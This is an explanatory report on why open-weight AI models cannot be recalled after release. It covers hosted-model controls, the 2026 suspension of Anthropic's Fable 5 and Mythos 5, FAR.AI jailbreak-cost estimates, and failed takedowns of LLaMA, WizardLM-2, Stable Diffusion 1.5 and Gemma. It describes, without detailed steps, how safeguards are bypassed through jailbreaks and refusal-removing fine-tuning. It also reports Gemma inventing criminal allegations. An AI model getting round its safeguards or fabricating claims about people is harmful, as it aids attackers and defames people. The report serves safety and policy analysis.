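# Why open-weight AI models cannot be recalled or controlled after release, and what this means for safety testing

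## What publishing a model's weights gives away

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the main models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are instead hosted models, which stay on computers that the developer or its partners control and which users reach over the internet. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall them, correct every copy, see how people use them or choose who does. Many safety measures for advanced AI rely on those abilities, so it is not obvious what a safety test of an open-weight model should measure.

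### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm works through vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens the weights to dials, and much of what the model has learned lies in their settings. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which the company posted in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the files at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary external hard drive.

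To use the files, someone loads them into the memory of suitable chips and runs a program, usually a free one, that combines them with the user's text and produces an answer piece by piece. Memory is the main hurdle. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The weights fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each, with some loss of precision. An NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 at the time. By their count, the smaller version needed at least eight of these chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. The larger version needed eleven just to load, and twelve, at about $300,000, to work with the longest texts the model accepts. Renting the chips from a cloud company is often easier.

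Kimi K3 is larger still, although Moonshot stores it at only about four and a half bits per weight. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that the company recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run it. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) reports that Google designed Gemma 4 12B to run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier, but cautioned that small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

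Hardware requirements limit who can use the strongest open-weight models, but anyone with enough money and skill can meet them, and the developer has no say in who does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) expects the direct risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and modifying such models is expensive. However, one capable team can strip a model's protections and publish the result for everyone else. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself and has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

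### Open-weight and open source

Most open-weight models are not fully open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, the readable instructions from which anyone can rebuild the program, under a licence with few restrictions. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access. At the lowest level, no outsider can use the model. Higher levels offer access through apps and programming interfaces, and then downloadable weights. The highest levels add data and code, first with some restrictions and finally with none.

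Licences also differ. Llama's has restrictive conditions, while Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model, and requires a separate agreement mainly from companies that sell access to it as a service and have revenue above $20 million a year. But developers give up control over a finished model when they publish its weights. Keeping the data and code private doesn't restore that control, and it makes the model harder to examine.

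### What a host can do, and what becomes of it

Every request to a hosted model and every answer from it passes through the host's computers. The host can therefore require users to identify themselves, keep logs and check them for signs of misuse, and filter requests and answers. It can also update the model or the filters for all users at once, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. Such measures, which depend on controlling who reaches a model and how, are called access control. For example, Anthropic automatically screens requests to its Claude models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

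None of these powers extends to a copy on somebody else's machine:

| Host's power | What becomes of it for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Identify users | A download page can ask for a name, but the files can then pass to anyone. |
| Log and monitor | Requests and answers stay on the user's computers, and the developer receives no record of them. |
| Filter | The filter is a separate program, which the user need not run. |
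| Patch | The developer can publish a better version. The old one keeps working, and nobody has to switch. |
| Suspend an account | The model runs without an account. |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can take down its own download page. Files on other disks are unaffected. |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this if the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what someone who obtains a copy of a model can do without the developer's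 cooperation or even its knowledge: retrain it for another purpose, combine it with other models, shrink it so that it runs more cheaply, build it into an autonomous agent, and pass it on.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and never download them. The host has all the powers in the table over its own customers, and could filter and monitor as strictly as any developer. But the developer has no general way to make the host do so, and if one host bans a customer, that customer can try another or download the model.

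Users benefit from the same loss of control. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, which some kinds of safety research require, and check the developer's claims for themselves. A hospital or law firm can keep sensitive records on its own premises, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. Open-weight models are also often cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports that on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A downloaded model also frees its user from dependence on one supplier. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed the risk of that dependence. Open weights can also help people defending against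 cyberattacks. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in on its own platform in 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### Why the safeguards do not bind someone who holds the weights

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to protect their models. System-level safeguards, like the filters and monitors described above, run beside the model on the host's computers. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, and the most common is a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

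Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the system-level safeguards, which takes no skill because the model works without them. Developers sometimes publish filters along with their weights, but these don't stop anyone who chooses not to use them. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that want ready-made protection in a product.

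Model-level safeguards come with the files, but they are weak because of the order in which a model learns. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage, from trillions of words and word fragments. Later training teaches it to refuse certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. The tendency to refuse is much easier to change. Businesses ordinarily adapt a model to their work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can weaken refusals as readily as it can teach legal drafting. In its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI described refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. Researchers have begun to measure the safety gap, which is the difference between the dangerous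 capability a model shows with its safeguards and without them.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues report that harmless, commonly used data was enough to do this in some experiments, so a well-meaning company may end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded.

A more robust option is to remove hazardous texts from the pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn what they contain. AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing information along with the request, and it is still unclear how well filtering works for a subject like hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

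Users also trick hosted models into answering harmful requests, and customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some hosts sell. The main advantage of hosting is that when a host discovers a trick, it can block it for everyone and close the accounts involved, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only warn people and improve its next release.

### Stopping downloads, recalling copies, governing use

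After a model's weights are released, a developer or a government might try to stop new downloads, recall the model (end the use of copies people already have), or govern what people do with those copies. Arguments about open weights often fail to distinguish between these aims.

Developers can partly stop downloads by deleting their own page, and sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the copies they host. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but not to motivated ones, who can look for copies stored or posted elsewhere. AISI also expects that halting downloads would slow the spread, and suggests that developers offer a safer replacement to make a harmful model obsolete sooner.

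To recall a model, someone would have to know where every copy is and have some control over each one. In its *Gemma 4* announcement in April 2026, Google reported over 400 million downloads of the Gemma family and more than 100,000 variants made by other people. Many of those downloads must be repeats, but the count does not show who still has the files, and no one can remotely detect a copy on a machine without an internet connection. Researchers are developing hidden marks that would let an investigator trace a variant back to its source. These marks are harder to preserve once users can alter the weights, and even a mark that survives does not disable the copy it identifies.

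Rules about use work only to the extent that someone can find the users. The Kimi K3 licence requires users to obey the law and the makers of very large products to display the model's name. A big company will probably comply because it can be found and has a reputation to protect, but an anonymous user has little reason to. The licence also has no clause letting Moonshot demand that a user delete the model. Criminal law still covers anyone who commits a crime with a downloaded model, but it usually takes effect after the harm.

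Succeeding at one of the three does not mean succeeding at the others. For example, a government could ban a model's distribution while every existing copy remains legal to use, or ban its use but be unable to find the users.

The best open-weight models also trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average from January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI's general capability index. That summer, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills. So an ability that one developer offers only behind account checks and filters may appear in a downloadable model within a year.

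Assessments of hosted models often include the host's protections. Tse and colleagues, who set out to adapt an existing risk framework to open weights, found that many of its protocols assumed the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Suppose a developer finds that its hosted model can help with a dangerous task, adds filters, monitoring and identity checks, tests the model with these protections in place and certifies it as acceptably safe. If the developer later publishes the weights, that certification doesn't show that a copy running without the protections is safe.

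## A hosted model switched off in one evening: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer worldwide, and less than three weeks later it restored them with a stronger filter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a minor flaw. Customers had no copies of the models, so Anthropic only had to stop answering their requests. To get the same result, an open-weight developer would need several things that Anthropic had that evening but that developers lose when they publish a model's weights.

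### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public, with filters meant to stop users from accessing the model's hacking skills. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. The government learned of their report.

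At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reports that it required a licence for any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and any transfer to a foreign national. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models kept running.

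The government restored access in stages. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Customers using Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards.

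The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response. Anthropic replied that the technique produced only routine defensive work. It gave the same task of exploiting the flaw to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in defending its product, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's findings, also described them as prompts for defensive work. The shutdown showed that a host can withdraw a model quickly, but if Anthropic and Moussouris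 are right, it did little to keep this skill from attackers.

### What made the shutdown possible

When the letter arrived, Anthropic and the cloud companies serving its models held the only known working copies. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people would have downloaded them about 300,000 times by then, at the rate they download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A much larger model would attract fewer downloads, and many downloads are repeats, but a single copy outside Anthropic's control would have been enough for someone to post the weights again.

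Lutnick could also address the order to a known company. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Anthropic has offices, American executives and a business to lose, and it complied the same evening while saying publicly that the order was wrong. If the weights had been public, a letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing them further, and similar letters might have led American websites to take down their copies. But the department could not have written to unknown people who had already downloaded the weights, and many of them would have been abroad, where American penalties are hard to enforce.

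Anthropic then needed only to stop serving the models, which took hours and cut off every customer at once, whether or not they agreed. The shutdown was much broader than the order required. Lutnick had restricted foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had not collected the information needed to tell them apart. If the weights had been public, there would have been no central service to stop, and each user would have had to decide whether to delete the files. Some companies would have deleted them on legal advice, but a foreign intelligence service, the kind of user Lutnick said he feared, would have had no reason to.

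While the models were off, Anthropic could repair them. It trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous hacking work. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints after the relaunch that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks.

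Users could not exploit the bypass on Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on it, or keep the old version afterwards. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could still have published the new classifier, but users could have kept running the original model without it, and the original model's weakness would have been widely known. Anthropic would also have had no record of whether anyone had exploited that weakness. For Fable 5, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate such cases.

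Restoring access in stages also depended on hosting. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his June 26 letter and allowed their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic could open the model to those organisations and keep it closed to others. A developer can similarly share weights with a few partners under contract, but once it publishes them, it can no longer limit who has them.

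### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The government's legal power to issue the order is doubtful. American export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover technology and software as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's own country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order was based on the assumption that someone who types a request to Fable 5 and reads the answer has received an export, or that Anthropic has released the model to them.

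Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". A user of the model never sees its weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access to controlled items, since it voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

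The government's best counter-argument may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Someone who sends a hosted model enough requests can copy part of its ability without touching the weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rules still exclude that version. If the possibility of slow and difficult reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make giving access to a hosted model one.

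In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers another theory, that a model's answers could count as controlled technology. The rules cover information needed to develop or use certain equipment and software, including some tools for cyberattacks, and a model might give a user such information. Under this theory, it doesn't matter whether the user receives the model. But Lutnick's order named the two models, not any type of answer, and it applied to people who had never asked about hacking. His letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a restriction on foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown calls that reach unprecedented.

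Rozenshtein regards the weights as the most natural target for export controls, because they are the technology itself. However, Anthropic never sent them to its customers. The political scientist Andrew Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that users abroad get access to a hosted model's capabilities but never possess the model. The law therefore fits weights better than access, even though it can be enforced far more effectively on access, and the rules exclude much published material anyway.

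Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, leaving the courts little time to settle the matter. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American AI chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The rule regulates chip sales to data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so it does not resolve whether using a hosted model is an export.

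Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic chose to comply on June 12 and negotiate afterwards, as most large companies facing criminal penalties would. Thousands of independent holders of a published model would not all have done the same, and some could have kept using their copies while they waited for a court to rule.

### The objections to the order

The government acted without a public procedure. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it on June 16. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee in July that other government departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said the order rested on the government's own risk assessment, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also said companies now knew that BIS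 had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily before a release.

Members of both parties objected. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence he had used, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for published standards and a way for companies to appeal. Anthropic says it accepts a government power to block unsafe models if the law sets out a fair and transparent process. The company had an obvious interest in criticising this order, but the legislators' questions don't depend on whether it was right about the flaw.

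Some of this secrecy resulted from how quickly the government acted. Lutnick could act within days of the launch because an "is informed" letter requires no public consultation. A law could keep this kind of emergency power but require the government to publish its reasons afterwards and let the company challenge them. Such a law would not make published weights easier to withdraw.

Security professionals had a more practical complaint. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Defenders use AI models to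 find flaws in their own systems and write code to prove that the flaws are real, much the same work that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Moussouris argued that no fix could block this work without making the model less useful for defence, and Anthropic's admission that the new classifier flags more harmless requests partly supports her.

Shutting down a hosted model usually hurts defenders, because everyone who relies on the model loses access. Defenders had no access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, while attackers could turn to other models. This kind of shutdown can't take an open-weight model away from defenders or attackers who run it on their own machines.

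### Hosted models have broken safeguards too

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that hosted models are not secure either. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of four hosted models against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other dangers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks, or ways past a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

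The researchers built a program that generated attacks automatically, and they sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same program would have to spend to find one:

| Hosted model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
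|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

These estimates depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and a more skilled attacker might do better against any of the four models. But the gap between the models is too large to dismiss. A company can host a model and still protect it badly, and until it fixes the weakness, someone determined to misuse the model can get much of what an unprotected open-weight model would give them.

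The main difference is whether the developer can fix weaknesses after release. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found is of a known type, with a defence that other developers already use in their products. xAI and Google could therefore add these defences for all their users at once. In another FAR.AI test, of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the researchers warned that once someone shares a working bypass, people can use it indefinitely, because the developer cannot patch copies it has already released. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* also notes that people with little skill can reuse such a bypass for many requests.

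Anthropic knew by June 12 about the bypass that Amazon reported. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could block the bypass for every user, and it had done so almost completely by July 1. If the model had been downloadable, people who wanted to misuse it would not have needed the bypass for long, because they could have trained it to stop refusing.

Patching has limits. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for its models, and a host can fix a problem only if it notices it and is willing to spend money and annoy some customers. FAR.AI's results suggest that not every host has done this. Still, a company that hosts its model can correct its mistakes, and regulators can press it to do so. Once a developer has published the weights, pressure on it can affect only its next release.

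### The open-weight model released the same week

On June 13, the day after Anthropic's shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model has 753 billion weights, which take up 1.51 terabytes. Its licence lets people use, change and sell it freely, and Z.ai advertised it as having "no regional limits", as quoted by SemiAnalysis.

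Lutnick's order applied to two models from one American company and had no effect on GLM-5.2. For the two weeks before Fable 5 returned, a foreign national in California could not use Anthropic's newest model but could download Z.ai's. GLM-5.2 was still some months behind even the previous generation of leading American models on hacking tasks. But if the US government had later found a dangerous flaw in GLM-5.2, Z.ai could have shut down only its own hosted service, however willing it was to help.

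The shutdown also gave customers a reason to consider such models. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that the ban was "a great move for China". The five senators warned that companies and governments might adopt Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones without notice. They pointed out that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, though other factors, such as a new model, could explain the rise.

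In their June letter, the House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models that were still unrestricted had the same capability that worried him in Fable 5. Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, did for the flaws in Amazon's report. It was among the eight models that reproduced the demonstration.

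## Published models whose makers tried to take them back, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because its customers had no copies. Between 2023 and 2025, four other companies tried to withdraw models after copies had left their control, and people could still get each model afterwards. Meta asked websites to remove its leaked LLaMA weights, and Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it. Runway took down its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Google removed Gemma from one of the services where people could use it.

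### Meta and the leaked LLaMA weights, March 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central server holds it. Other people soon put the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face.

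On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice about the project llama-dl, which it accused of hosting its LLaMA model or helping people download it. The notice also alleged that all or most of other users' copies of the project infringed Meta's rights. Because there were more than 100 copies, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 projects, which removed them from GitHub but not from any other website.

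GitHub had no control over the file-sharing networks. CyberScoop had already reported that people could easily download LLaMA through torrents, and that someone had asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a link to one of them. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They also thought Meta had barely vetted the people it approved.

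Meta arguably had the best legal case of the four companies, since it had never given the public permission to use the model, but it still couldn't get the leaked files back. In July 2023 it published a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. That probably did more than the notices to reduce interest in the leaked version.

### Microsoft and WizardLM-2, April 2024

WizardLM-2 was a family of three language models from WizardLM, a team of Microsoft researchers based in Beijing. On April 15, 2024, the team announced in *Introducing WizardLM-2* that it had posted the weights of the smallest and largest models under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. It promised the middle one within days. A few hours later, Microsoft deleted the weights from GitHub and Hugging Face.

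The team apologised the next day. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, it said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive and other harmful output, because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which cites a report by The Information.

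Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. By April 16, a Hugging Face user called alpindale had uploaded the largest model as *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. OctoAI, a company that rented out access to models, had put it into service at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept it available as an "experimental" model and ran its own toxicity tests, a check Microsoft's researchers had missed, when people were already using the model.

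More than two years later, the copies were still in use. In July 2026, alpindale's page, which still described the team's technical paper as "upcoming", showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. In May 2026, the commercial host Featherless was still offering access to the same copy on its page *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024).

Microsoft noticed its mistake within hours, but by then it could not recall the models it had published. It could still withhold only the middle-sized model, which the team had not yet posted. A failed safety test can stop the release of a model's weights only if the developer runs the test before publishing them.

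### Runway and Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the New York company Runway created and published in 2022. Another company, Stability AI, paid for the computing power. The training data came from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and their captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The observatory also identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

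David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering such versions. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making the old model disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet". He expected copies to remain, but to be hard enough to find that most people would not come across them.

Runway deleted its Hugging Face page eight months later, on August 29, 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still public. Hugging Face said it had not removed the page itself. People had downloaded the model from the page more than six million times in the month before its removal, according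 to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), by AI safety experts who had been pressing the companies to act.

The model stayed available on Civitai, a site popular with makers of AI images, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told the same experts that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. People also reposted it on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file that it describes as "hash-identical" to Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly the same. When one user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked on Hugging Face's forum why Runway's page had stopped working, someone replied with the address of another copy.

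That copy belongs to *SD v1.5*, a community page on Hugging Face, and was last updated nine days after Runway deleted the original. In November 2025 the page listed 2.36 million downloads for it. Hugging Face's counts normally cover the past month, so the copy was probably getting about 40% as many downloads as the original had in its last month. Some of the original's other users had surely moved to newer image generators, and others used different copies.

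Runway removed only its own page. Hugging Face could also have removed the copies, and it could have found exact ones by comparing hashes. Thiel's plan depended on hosts removing copies, but Hugging Face, the biggest host of AI models, let several stay up.

### Google and Gemma, autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had generated false criminal allegations against her. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, the model responded with false claims and links to nonexistent news articles. On October 31, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said that AI Studio was for developers and that it had never meant consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, VentureBeat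 reported, and anyone could still download the weights.

In a second letter on November 21, summarised in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". She was right that closing AI Studio did not affect those applications. She also told Google to shut its models down "completely until you can control them", but Google could do that only for the models it hosted.

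She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not make up allegations when asked the same question. This suggests that Google could have made Gemma answer it better before release.

Google removed a convenient way for the public to use Gemma but left the model available to developers, and never tried to recall it. This was a reasonable response to people mistaking a developer's tool for a reference work, though it inconvenienced some legitimate users. Since Google had not said whether it would preserve existing AI Studio projects, VentureBeat advised companies to save their work before a developer withdraws a model. A company that does this by downloading the weights protects itself against losing the model, but also creates another copy that Google cannot withdraw.

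### How copies multiply

The simplest copy is a mirror, an identical set of files at another address. Anyone with a fast connection and enough disk space can make one, even of the largest models. An individual user posted the weight files of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on a separate Hugging Face page within eight days of the model's release. File-sharing networks can spread copies more widely, because everyone who downloads a file through them can also pass it on.

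Users can make a model easier to keep and run by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The largest WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* offers versions at between two and eight bits. At two bits per weight, the model would need only about 35 gigabytes, plus some overhead. Someone who could not have run the original may therefore be able to run a version that the developer did not make.

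Fine-tuned descendants are harder to trace. They keep most of what the original learned, but their files differ from it, so a host that searches for exact copies will miss them. Comfy-Org's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 lists 1,098 fine-tuned descendants. Many are harmless, but Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Microsoft's researchers had built WizardLM-2 itself by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, so even if Microsoft had recovered every copy, others could have fine-tuned the same base model again.

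Many copies never appear on a public page because they are kept on company servers, backup disks and machines with no internet connection. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open weights, notes that officials may struggle to monitor a modified model unless whoever modified it uploads it publicly. No copy sends information back to its developer or needs permission to run. If a developer built such a check into the software it supplies with a model, users could run the weights with other software.

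Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to its GLM-5.2. About nine days after Z.ai released them, the model's Hugging Face page (Z.ai, *GLM-5.3*, 2026) showed 410,074 downloads in the last month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

These downloads do not represent 410,074 different holders. A company's servers may fetch the same files every time they start, and many people delete a model after trying it. On the other hand, one person can download a model once and copy it to a hundred machines. The total also leaves out downloads of the compressed versions from their own pages. Nobody knows how many lasting copies exist, so the following shares are assumptions:

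| Step | Copies |
|---|---|
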